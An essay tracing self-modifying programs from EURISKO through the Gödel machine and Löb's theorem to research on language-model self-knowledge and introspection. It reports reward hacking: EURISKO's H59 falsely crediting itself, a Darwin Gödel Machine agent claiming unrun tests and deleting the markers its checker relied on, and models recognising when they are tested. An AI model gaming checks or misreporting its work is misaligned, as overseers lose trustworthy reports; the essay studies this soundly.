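Lenat built EURISKO to overcome the limits of AM, a program he had written for his doctorate. AM explored elementary mathematics with 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "to study a concept, look for examples of it". Starting from sets, it reached the natural numbers, the primes, and the conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. After about 200 discoveries, it began to find less of value. According to Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, the share of new concepts that were good fell from 62.5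 per cent to under 10, and AM started defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat decided that heuristics written for sets did not suit numbers, and that the program needed a way to produce new heuristics.

### Heuristics stored like everything else

EURISKO stores each thing it deals with as a unit, a record with named slots. One unit describes the energy gun, a weapon in a war game. Its Worth slot rates how useful energy guns are on a ship. Its MyWorth slot, which is part of the program's representation of itself, rates how useful the unit has been to EURISKO. Both ratings run from 0 to 1000 and started at 500. Worth fell to 100 because players could buy enough armour for their ships to make the gun harmless. MyWorth fell to 400 because EURISKO had spent time comparing the gun with other weapons and got little from it.

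Heuristics are units too, with slots that record when they apply, what actions they take, how they have been used, and how they are rated. EURISKO runs a heuristic from these slots, so changing a slot changes what the program does. A heuristic that can specialise or generalise a unit can do the same to another heuristic, or to itself.

Lenat therefore saw no need to separate meta-rules from rules the way TEIRESIAS did. EURISKO later drew the distinction, mainly for what Lenat called aesthetic reasons. It kept the distinction because it had detected that running a rule on other rules usually took much longer than running it on ordinary concepts. To test a new rule, the program might have to use it to create and test a dozen concepts.

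### One cycle

EURISKO's main loop chooses a task from an agenda, works on it and then reviews what happened:

```
repeat:
    recheck the reasons for the task at the top of the agenda
    if its priority drops below the next task's: put it back and look again
    collect the heuristics that might help with the task
    run those whose conditions hold, until they finish or time runs out
    record the time used, the new units and any failures
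    adjust ratings and add follow-up tasks
```

For decades outsiders could not check how this worked in practice, because Lenat's files at Stanford were password-protected until he died. White_Flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes how a programmer found the source code of both programs among those files in November 2023. Another enthusiast has since got EURISKO running with almost no changes, and seveno4's *EURISKO* repository gives instructions for doing so. The archive also holds Lenat's log of a run on 20 March 1981.

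The run began with perfect squares. EURISKO had no examples of them, so a heuristic called H7 proposed a task to find some, with a priority of 825. Another heuristic, H10, could get examples from the results of squaring numbers, but there were none yet. EURISKO added a task to collect them and put the original task back at half its priority, 412. It then squared 200 numbers, returned to the original task and recorded 200 perfect squares. Each task carried the name of the heuristic that had proposed it, so the program had a record of which heuristic to credit.

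### When heuristics rewrite heuristics

In one of Lenat's examples, the method worked as he hoped. A heuristic had worked many times, so another heuristic prompted EURISKO to generalise it by replacing an "and" in its conditions with "or". The new version passed its preliminary relevance test far more often, but was truly relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, such as one against ever replacing "and" with "or" in a condition. Most of these were probably too sweeping, so the program applied each one only some of the time and tracked its results. Two survived, one in altered form.

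The 1981 log records a much less productive stretch. A heuristic called H1 was for making narrower versions of anything that was occasionally useful but mostly produced worthless results. H1 itself fitted this description, so EURISKO began specialising it. Two other heuristics did this by picking slots at random and changing their contents.

By task 217, the program had made 42 variants of H1. Fifteen differed from the original only in their description or the message they printed, in one case by the loss of the word "a". Seven differed only in having a lower rating. Only five had different conditions for applying. Meanwhile, H1's rating rose from 705 to 713.

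Most of the variants still did what H1 did, so they made the same proposals. When EURISKO reached a heuristic called H5, it worked through 28 consecutive tasks to create specialised versions of H5, nearly all of them credited to H1's variants. This is a bad case of the utility problem, since the program was generating useless rules faster than it removed them. The log also shows that someone stopped the run, added a missing case to a faulty function and edited the heuristic that was supposed to delete poor concepts.

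In the same month, Greiner (1981) wrote in *Overview of EURISKO* that users were still making almost all significant changes to the program, although nearly every part of it could be modified. Lenat had made the control loop a unit so that EURISKO could rewrite it, but he reported that doing so always led to bugs. The program did better with small changes to its Lisp code. Lisp has a quick test for whether two things are the same object and a slower one for whether they have the same contents, and EURISKO tried swapping one for the other throughout its own code. Most of the swaps were useless or harmful, but a few made it faster.

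### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat typed in 146 units describing the game and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one huge gun. Most human entrants brought similar fleets, and the game's designers had calculated that the best possible fleet had about twenty giant ships.

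EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and tried to express the reason for the outcome as a design rule. It then used the rule to guide the next alteration. According to Johnson, it simulated about 10,000 battles. The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, the fleet lost 50 ships in four exchanges of fire but destroyed 19 of the opponent's 20. It won the national tournament in 1981.

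Some of EURISKO's best ideas exploited gaps in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so it designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit left 100, so the ship fought on as before. Another idea came from a simulation in which a lifeboat happened to survive round after round because nothing could hit it. The final fleet included a tiny ship of this kind.

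The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a very different fleet of fast, unarmoured ships. One general heuristic carried over, that the best design is usually nearly but not quite extreme. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, so he withdrew.

Lenat did much of the work himself. After about every twelve hours of computing, he read through the results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and EURISKO 40 per cent, and said that neither could have won alone. Nobody could check that estimate without a comparison run in which he didn't intervene. The wins show that he and EURISKO together found designs that experienced players had missed.

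### A heuristic that took the credit

One of the first heuristics EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a rating of 999. Lenat was excited but could not see why it was rated so highly. He watched it run and found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, though it had contributed nothing to the conjecture.

H59 could do this without any notion of cheating, because EURISKO altered heuristics and kept those with high ratings, and heuristics could write to the records on which the ratings depended. EURISKO would keep a rule that wrote its own name in the right place as surely as one that made discoveries, and the first kind was probably much easier to find by chance.

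Lenat found this sort of trick hard to prevent, because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and could have altered any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the program could not modify it. Every reflective system has a fixed kernel so that it can run, but Lenat needed his to keep the ratings reliable. Protecting only the procedure that calculates ratings wouldn't be enough, since H59 got its score by falsifying the credit records that procedure read. The protected code would also have to control which parts of the program could write to those records.

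Another heuristic was that all heuristics made by the program were terrible and should be deleted. Luckily, as Lenat noted, EURISKO deleted that one among the first, which ended the problem.

### What made AM work

AM's reputation raised the question of how much of its success came from its general method and how much from choices its author had made along the way. The same question applies to EURISKO. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM to illustrate a wider complaint about AI research, that people built large, impressive programs without clearly stating what theory the programs embodied, so others had nothing stable to build on. They found AM's performance impressive and its techniques somewhat obscure.

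In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown explained that AM had been altering short Lisp programs rather than really exploring mathematics. Each program tested whether something was an example of a concept. The test for "a set whose members are all sets", for instance, takes about two lines. Replacing "set" with "list" gives a test for a list whose members are all lists, which is another sensible concept. Lisp's inventor had built it on mathematical ideas, so small changes to Lisp programs often gave meaningful mathematics.

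This also explains AM's decline. As its concepts grew, their definitions went from a couple of lines to half a page, and a random change to half a page of code usually breaks it. Lenat had the same problem when he first let heuristics modify one another, because many had conditions or actions more than a page long. He got better results after he split them into dozens of specialised slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3.

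The explanation is persuasive, but it came after the fact, and Lenat conceded that it was circular to use it to interpret the cases it was drawn from. EURISKO's results outside Traveller and circuit design were modest. In about 500 hours on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting, including 11 useful heuristics, but none of the heuristics was both powerful and specific to sets or numbers. In a Usenet post, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed. Haase (1987) observed in *Discovery Systems* that the automated super-mathematicians AM seemed to promise had not appeared.

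### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models removed much of Lenat's difficulty with long pieces of code, because a model that can program rarely has to change code at random. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used such a model to build a coding agent that rewrites itself. The agent consists of a language model and ordinary code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The agent changes only this code, not the model.

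The system keeps an archive of agents and adds to it as follows:

```
repeat:
    pick a parent from the archive, favouring high scores and few offspring
    have the parent study its own failures on test problems and propose a change
    have the parent make the change to a copy of its own code
    test the copy on programming problems
    if the copy still works as a coding agent: add it to the archive
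```

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to repair. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes included better tools for viewing and editing files and a step that generates several solutions and chooses among them.

Zhang and colleagues also tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them. In one version, the original agent made all the changes, so agents that had become better at coding could not use that skill to make further improvements. Another version kept only the latest agent instead of an archive. Both did clearly worse than the full system. The archive probably helps because a change that lowers the score at first can still lead to better agents later. Some ancestors of the best agent had scored below their own parents,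 and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

The system also repeated H59's trick. Agents sometimes claimed to have run tests when they had not. The researchers asked the system to fix this and measured progress with a checker that looked in the agent's logs for special markers of real tool use. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, against explicit instructions, so the checker had nothing to detect. The checker was not part of the agent's code, but as with H59, controlling what the checker read was enough to get a high score.

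### What a passed test establishes

Suppose the courier delivers 80 per cent of its parcels on time, and it tries 20 changes to its route planner on 50 trips each. Even if none of the changes makes any difference, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one will score 90 per cent or more by luck. A program that keeps the best scorer will then record an improvement that isn't there. The remedy is to test the winner again on new trips.

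More trips also reduce the effect of luck, but they don't cover situations the test leaves out. EURISKO's fleet was excellent under the 1981 rules, but Lenat readily admitted that it offered few lessons for a real navy. Tests can also miss rare failures. A change that makes the courier drive into the river once in every thousand trips has a 74 per cent chance of getting through 300 test trips without an accident.

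A score can also rise because the change affected the measurement, as with H59 and the missing markers. The tester can guard against this by using a record the program can't write to, such as the pharmacy's record of when the parcel arrived. Any self-change that touches logging, timing or scoring deserves suspicion, whatever its effect on the result.

When a program will go on changing itself, its current score is also not quite the right measure. A change could make the courier slightly better at deliveries but much worse at judging later changes, and the changed courier would still score higher on a test of deliveries. To detect this, the tester has to let several generations run and compare how the descendants do, which takes far longer than a single test. A proof could in principle cover every case, including the ones nobody thought to try, but only if the builder can describe the program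 and its world exactly.

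## Letting a program change itself after a proof

The Gödel machine is a design for a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is worth making. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how a formal system can contain statements about itself. The machine has two parts that run side by side, a solver and a searcher. The solver does the ordinary work and can be any existing program, such as the courier's software. The searcher looks for a program that would alter the machine's code, called a rewrite, and a proof that running the rewrite is better than not running it. A rewrite may alter anything, including the searcher.

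### The axioms

The searcher's proofs start from axioms that the builder stores in the initial program. Besides arithmetic and probability theory, they describe:

- how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory from one step to the next;
- the complete text of the initial program, including the searcher;
- how the environment may respond to what the machine does, usually as a range of possible probabilities;
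- the utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life, taking the cost of computing into account.

A program can contain its own full description without circularity. It needs only the kind of self-quotation that produced the sentence in Montague's proof, which also lets a program print its own text.

These axioms describe only the machine's first state. To establish a later state, the searcher can calculate forward from the start, or it can read part of the memory and record the contents as a theorem with the time attached. Schmidhuber allows the second method because the computation has already shown that the theorem is true. Some parts of memory can't be read this way, such as the address of the current instruction, which changes many times while the program is reading it. The machine therefore first checks whether reading a part of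 memory would change it.

### The switch

The machine runs a rewrite only when a proof ends in a target theorem, which has this form:

```
expected utility if the machine switches to the rewrite at time t
    > expected utility if it does not switch at time t
```

The theorem includes a time because checking a proof takes a while, and a rewrite that was worthwhile earlier may no longer be. "Not switching" means continuing to run the current program, which keeps searching and may switch to a better rewrite later.

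Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and its utility is the number of problems it solves. The current solver takes 50 steps per problem, so it would solve 20. A rewrite takes 200 steps to install and ends the search, but the new solver needs only 20 steps per problem. It would solve 40 in the remaining 800 steps, so the rewrite increases utility. With T steps left, the rewrite increases utility if (T − 200)/20 is greater than T/50, which is true when T is above about 333. With 300 steps left, the machine would solve 5 problems with the rewrite and 6 without it.

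Suppose that another 100 steps of searching would turn up a different rewrite, which also takes 200 steps to install but cuts the time to 10 steps a problem. If the machine waited for it, it would solve 700/10 = 70 problems. The target theorem for the first rewrite is then false, and a machine with true axioms can't prove it. To approve the first rewrite, the machine has to rule out anything better, for example by proving that no program solves these problems in under 20 steps each and that none takes under 200 steps to install.

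### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber proved that every change the machine makes in this way is globally optimal, meaning that running the rewrite now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another. The proof is short because the target theorem already compares the rewrite with everything the searcher might find later. The machine therefore won't make a small improvement if its own search would have led to something better.

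The guarantee of global optimality holds only relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial searcher, and it assumes that the axioms are consistent. Consistent axioms can still be false. If a builder includes the axiom "the bridge is always open" and the bridge sometimes closes, the machine will prove falsehoods even if its axioms are consistent. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will find any improvement. It still holds if the searcher works for the machine's whole life without completing a proof.

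The theorem also doesn't cover the decision to search. Suppose the solver in the example waits while the searcher works. If the proof takes 300 steps, 700 remain, and the machine solves 25 problems after the rewrite, compared with 20 without a search. If the proof takes 400 steps, the machine solves 20, the same number as without a search. With a 300-step proof, searching helps only if the machine starts with more than about 833 steps.

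If the proof takes 600 steps, 400 remain. In those 400 steps the rewrite would solve 10 problems and the old solver 8, so the machine switches, which is the right choice under the theorem. A machine without the proof searcher would have solved 20. Under bounded optimality, which evaluates the program as a whole, this loss would count against the machine.

### Löb's theorem

The optimality theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, but by Gödel's theorem on consistency, the machine can't prove this itself. In 1955 Martin Löb proved a related theorem. If a system can prove "if I can prove p, then p is true", then it can prove p. The proof can start from Gödel's result:

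1. Suppose that system T proves "if T proves p, then p".
2. Add not-p to T as an extra axiom. The larger system proves that T does not prove p.
3. T fails to prove p exactly when adding not-p causes no contradiction. The larger system has therefore proved its own consistency.
4. Only an inconsistent system can do that. Adding not-p to T must therefore cause a contradiction, which means that T proves p.

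Löb's theorem is surprising because "if I can prove p, then p is true" looks like a modest claim. As Critch (2016) explains in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, a system that proves this claim for a false statement p also proves p. If a system could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove the claim for "0 = 1", and therefore prove that 0 = 1.

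### Approving a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for self-modifying programs in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They considered agents that take an action only after proving that it serves their goal. Suppose the courier is such an agent, and it wants to replace itself with a faster version that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. It knows that the new version will cross a bridge only after proving that crossing is safe. To conclude that the new version will cross only safe bridges, it needs this:

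```
for every bridge b:
    if the axioms prove "crossing b is safe", then crossing b is safe
```

By Löb's theorem, the courier can prove this line for a particular bridge only if it can already prove that the bridge is safe. It would have to work out its successor's decisions in advance, which would leave little point in having a successor. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) makes the general point that a proof system can trust its own proof of a statement only when it can already prove that statement.

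The courier can approve a successor that reasons from weaker axioms. A builder could give the courier a basic set of axioms, then an axiom that the basic set is reliable, then another that the enlarged set is reliable, and so on. With ten of these added axioms, the courier can approve a successor with nine, which can approve one with eight. Each version may be faster than the last but can prove less, and after ten generations the courier has only the basic set and can't approve another version that acts on its own proofs.

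The Gödel machine avoids part of this difficulty because it only compares two futures. The rewrite in the example ends the search, so the new program never acts on a proof, and the machine doesn't need to trust any future ones. The difficulty can return when a rewrite speeds up the searcher instead. Schmidhuber thought it might be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the short time the change takes. The natural argument is that a faster searcher will find useful rewrites sooner. This assumes that rewrites are useful whenever the searcher proves they are, and Löb's theorem prevents the machine from proving that in general. Other arguments might work for particular rewrites.

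Schmidhuber's paper doesn't mention Löb's theorem. He argues that any proof of a target theorem automatically takes account of all later self-changes, so the machine needs no separate level for judging how well it will judge. This is true of any such proof the machine finds, but the obstacle from Löb's theorem makes these proofs harder to find. Schmidhuber says the machine ignores unprovable improvements, and that people can't do much without a proof either. The comparison with people is not very convincing, since engineers often adopt a change because it did well in tests, and many of these changes turn out to be good.

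### Partial solutions

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, notes that one solution is for an agent to forbid its successor to act and use it only to prove theorems. The agent then never has to approve all of the successor's future judgements at once. For successors that do act, Weaver proposes reasoning about whether a statement is assertible, instead of the usual reasoning about whether it is true. This allows a system to verify its own soundness in a limited sense.

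Other researchers have weakened the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow self-referential sentences, and offers two that avoid the problem.

Limiting the length of proofs helps less than one might expect. An agent that accepts only proofs of up to 1,000 symbols could in principle check that none of them ends in a falsehood, but there are far too many. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which makes a general shortcut around this check unlikely. The same theorem can be useful when programs deal with one another. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) considers a program that cooperates if it finds a sufficiently short proof that the other player will cooperate. When the program plays an exact copy of itself,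 a short enough proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate. Critch's theorem then guarantees that such a proof exists if the length limit is high enough, so both copies find it and cooperate.

An agent that reasons with probabilities may not need a proof of its own reliability. It could consider its successor's conclusions 99.9 per cent likely to be true and approve the successor on that basis. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to such agents, according to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). The paper also sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would preserve their own properties. Schmidhuber had also remarked that probabilistic settings avoid some consistency problems, and thought a probabilistic Gödel machine might be the most realistic kind, since all hardware makes errors.

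The essay *escaping the loebian obstacle* argues that any agent that uses a logic must already believe, outside that logic, that its own proofs are reliable. The agent can extend the same belief to anyone else's proofs. A builder could turn this belief into a rule, such as "accept any new searcher that uses the present axioms and proof checker". The rule may well be sensible, but the machine would then be relying on the builder's judgement rather than on a proof that the new searcher is an improvement.

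### Attempts to build one

At IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber took up the practical problem in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011). Steunebrink described the work in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). He had built Sleight, a programming system whose programs can inspect and change their own variables and pending work. Like Brown, it uses a metacontinuation instead of a tower of interpreters. It divides its operation into tiny blocks and can stop to reflect between any two of them. On an ordinary desktop computer, this gave it about 50 million chances to reflect each second.

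Steunebrink considered the problem of reflecting at any moment solved, but the Gödel machine was unfinished. The team was still encoding the meaning of Sleight's instructions inside a Sleight program, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle. He also noted that automated provers usually assume the data they reason about won't change while they work, which is false if the data include the prover's own state. He was not too optimistic that one could write a Gödel machine, start it and just wait. He was also working on systems that people would supervise and correct as the systems grew.

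Later systems, such as the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, borrowed the name but replaced the proof with tests. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) require statistical evidence strong enough to limit the risk of accepting a bad change over the machine's whole run. For a total risk of 5 per cent over 20 expected candidates, the builder could allow each candidate a risk of 0.25 per cent. With high probability, the machine's utility then never falls, though it may never rise either. A stricter limit requires more testing and leads the machine to reject more good changes.

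*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) lists Schmidhuber in its references as a co-author of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates a coding agent by how well all its descendants perform. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a program that knew these ratings exactly could simulate a Gödel machine. A real program has to estimate the ratings from the descendants it has tested so far.

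### The cost of finding proofs

The usual objection to the Gödel machine is that finding proofs takes too long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries out proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of the time equal to its assumed probability. If one of them would find the proof quickly, the search takes at most a constant factor longer than running that technique alone, but the constant can be enormous. If a technique consists of 100 instructions, each chosen from two possibilities, its share is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so the search could take about 10³⁰ times as long. The machine can replace its searcher with a faster one, but it has to use the initial searcher to find the first proof.

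Schmidhuber's list of common questions includes the complaint that AI systems of the time could not prove nontrivial theorems without human help. That is no longer true. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, reports major AI-driven results in all areas of mathematics. As Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the conjecture held that one can get from any corner of a high-dimensional polyhedron to any other along its edges in fairly few steps, at most some polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions. In November 2026 an OpenAI model disproved it in a 57-page paper whose proof a computer has checked.

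These results greatly weaken the objection, because the optimality theorem holds for any initial searcher. A builder could have a model of this kind propose proofs and use a small, simple checker to reject the invalid ones. The search would still take up the machine's computing time. OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing time the Hirsch proof took, according to *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026). In the 1,000-step example, even a brilliant searcher is not worth running if it takes more than 400 steps.

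A target theorem also differs from a conjecture about polyhedra because it concerns a particular running program and everything that program might do later. If the machine includes a neural network with billions of parameters, the axioms can list them, but proving how the network will behave may be very hard.

### Axioms for a real environment

Even with a better prover, someone still has to supply the axioms. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which restates the Gödel machine for such models, treats the axioms and the utility function as data provided from outside. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture already had an exact mathematical statement, but nobody has a comparable statement of how a town behaves or of everything people want from a courier.

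Even in mathematics, somebody has to check that a formal statement means what people take it to mean, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*. For a courier, there may be no agreed meaning to check the formal statement against. In Schmidhuber's example, a reward axiom adds 3 to the machine's total whenever two input bits are both 1. Suppose the courier's builder uses this axiom and connects the bits to a button at the pharmacy, which the pharmacist presses when a parcel arrives. If the other axioms imply that the courier can press the button itself, the searcher could find a valid proof that the courier should press it all day.

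EURISKO's heuristic H59 got its high rating in much the same way. Schmidhuber points out that the machine can't replace its utility function with an easier one unless the switch scores higher under the present one. That protection doesn't help with the courier, which keeps its utility function and follows it exactly. Schmidhuber acknowledges that in some environments, which he calls uninteresting, the machine would maximise reward by deleting most of its software and repeating one action forever.

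Schmidhuber thought that scientists could formalise whatever they assume about the environment, since otherwise they could not write papers about it, but a formalised assumption can still be false. If an axiom states that the bridge is always open, the courier may prove that it should delete its code for planning detours, and it will be stranded the first time the bridge closes. The builder can avoid this by using weaker axioms that allow for many possible towns. In some of those towns the bridge closes every week, so the courier would have to weigh the detour code's value across all of them before deleting any of it. With axioms this weak, the courier may be able to prove very few changes worthwhile.

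## Testing what trained models know about themselves

A builder can read the courier's rules, profiles and axioms to find out what it represents about itself. A language model doesn't store this information in a form that testers can simply read, so they mostly ask the model about itself and compare its answers with measurements.

A model can answer a question about itself correctly without self-knowledge. It may be imitating the way people describe their own thoughts in its training text. It may infer the answer from the conversation, as any reader could. It may also tend to say yes to yes-or-no questions. A good test includes a comparison in which self-knowledge and one of these other explanations would produce different answers.

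### Recognising a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell a test from real use. They used 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use. After each record, they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation, and scored the record by the share of answers that indicated an evaluation.

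They then calculated how often a random evaluation record scores higher than a random record of ordinary use, a measure called AUROC. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1. The models got between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best.

A bias toward one answer has little effect on this measure, because a model that answers "evaluation" every time gives all the records the same score and gets 0.5. But a question that mentions evaluations could still make a model more suspicious of some ordinary records than of others. The results also depended on who wrote the records. Every judge rated one Claude model's ordinary sessions as the most like real use, so some of the apparent skill at recognising tests may be a reaction to writing style.

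Li and colleagues built on two earlier projects. In 2024, Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests whether models know facts about themselves and their circumstances. One of its seven parts asks whether short excerpts come from testing or from real use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested nine models on the same question, using 1,000 records from 61 sources. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on records of models working as agents. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), it still scored below a simple human baseline.

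All of these tests let a model draw inferences from the conversation, because that is the skill they measure. A model can notice that a request looks like an exam question without observing its own state. Questions about identity have a different weakness, since a model may have memorised the answers.

Clues in the text alone can make a safety test unreliable, because a model can use them to recognize that it is being tested. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites experiments in which explicit reasoning about being tested reduced models' covert actions, and removing that reasoning increased them. More realistic tests reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 showed awareness of being evaluated far more often in traditional tests than in real traffic. In tests that simulated real use, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate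 in real traffic.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Testers can also ask a model what it would do and then watch what it does. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested 12 models this way, using nine sets of behavioural tests. One set measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, with a separate rate for each academic subject. Each model predicted its own rates, and the researchers calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

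| What the model had to predict | Correlation with its behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its own rates, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its own rates, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The rates of capable AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |

The models did no better when the question was about themselves. A model's behaviour matched the average of other models' predictions about themselves better (0.35) than it matched the model's own predictions. The models evidently based their self-predictions on a rough theory of how AI assistants behave.

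On some tests there was almost nothing individual for the models to know about themselves, but on others most of the reliable variation was specific to each model. Asking a model about itself had one consistent effect, which was to make its answers more flattering. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Earlier results were more favourable, but the models had special training. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, used fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. They asked questions such as what the second character of the model's reply to a given prompt would be. Without fine-tuning, the models did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. The experiment then went as follows:

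1. Fine-tune Llama 70B on thousands of facts about its own behaviour.
2. Fine-tune a second model, GPT-4o, on the same number and mix of facts about Llama's behaviour.
3. Ask both to predict Llama's behaviour on new kinds of task.

Llama was 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o, although GPT-4o was the stronger model overall. Both models learned from the same examples, so the examples can't easily explain this advantage, and neither can imitation of human text. When Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to behave differently, its predictions shifted toward the new behaviour. A model might make these predictions by working out its reply internally and then reading off the second character. However, the ability was narrow and failed when the model had to predict something about a long output, such as a story.

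Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, questioned this comparison because Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and a model may predict similar models well without special access to itself. A fairer comparison would use a nearly identical model as the outside observer.

They therefore tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers from which training started. They measured which sentence in a pair a model gave the higher probability, and separately asked it which was better English. If a model had access to its own probabilities, its answers should have matched them better than they matched the probabilities of a model that differed only in those random numbers. They found no such advantage. This suggests that the ability doesn't appear automatically, but it doesn't refute the result with Llama,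 because these models weren't trained to predict themselves and the questions were about language.

When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models got better at predicting that behaviour. But the fine-tuning also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before it.

### Describing a tendency that training instilled

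A tester can control what there is for a model to know about itself by training it to have a new tendency. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as writing insecure code or making risky choices, and then asked the models about themselves. Song and colleagues describe how a model trained to write insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure".

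The original training text can't have contained this fact, since the tendency did not exist yet. If the tester asks in a new conversation with no code in it, the model can't infer the answer from context either. It is harder to rule out that fine-tuning made the model describe itself unfavourably whatever the question, so the tester should also ask about faults that the training did not instil.

Plunkett and colleagues designed an experiment whose results a general bias can't explain. They fine-tuned models to give randomly generated weights to the factors in a decision. In a choice between flats, quiet might count twice as much as price. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, report that the models stated these weights accurately, and that the experiment had strong controls against the models inferring them from the input. But the models may have stored the weights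 as facts about themselves during fine-tuning and recalled them later, without observing the decision as they made it.

### Planting a state and asking about it

Experimenters test whether a model can observe its current state by changing that state and asking the model about it. A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. To find a pattern for "bread", an experimenter can record the activations when the prompt is about bread and subtract the average for other words. The experimenter then adds this pattern to the activations during an unrelated task, which is called injection. Injection doesn't change the text the model reads, so the model can't infer the injection from the text.

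*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, November 2026) used injection to test the open model OLMo 3 32B. The researchers gave the model nine numbered sentences, injected a pattern into one of them, and asked which one they had altered. A tendency to say yes would not help in answering this question. The model chose the right sentence 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent for guessing.

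They also trained a very simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the model's activations, and it was right 99.1 per cent of the time. Early in the model's training, the classifier was already 98.3 per cent accurate, while the model's own answers were still at chance. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the classifier was right 37.2 per cent of the time. An injection evidently leaves a trace that is easy to read, so a model can learn to report it without being able to examine the rest of its processing. The model's accuracy also depended on where the injection was made, falling to 37.7 per cent at a later layer.

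Asking a model where an injection occurred avoids a problem with yes-or-no questions, which is that the injection itself can bias the model toward "yes". In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) asked a small Llama model whether it detected an injection, and under some settings it appeared to be right 97 per cent of the time. But the same injections pushed the model toward "yes" by almost exactly the same amount on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, so the apparent detection was only this bias. The same model could still pick out which of ten sentences had received the injection up to 88 per cent of the time.

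### What a detection rate is worth

The experiment that started this line of work used a yes-or-no question but had better controls. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. A trial counted only if the model reported the injection before writing the injected word, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect one. The same injections didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions.

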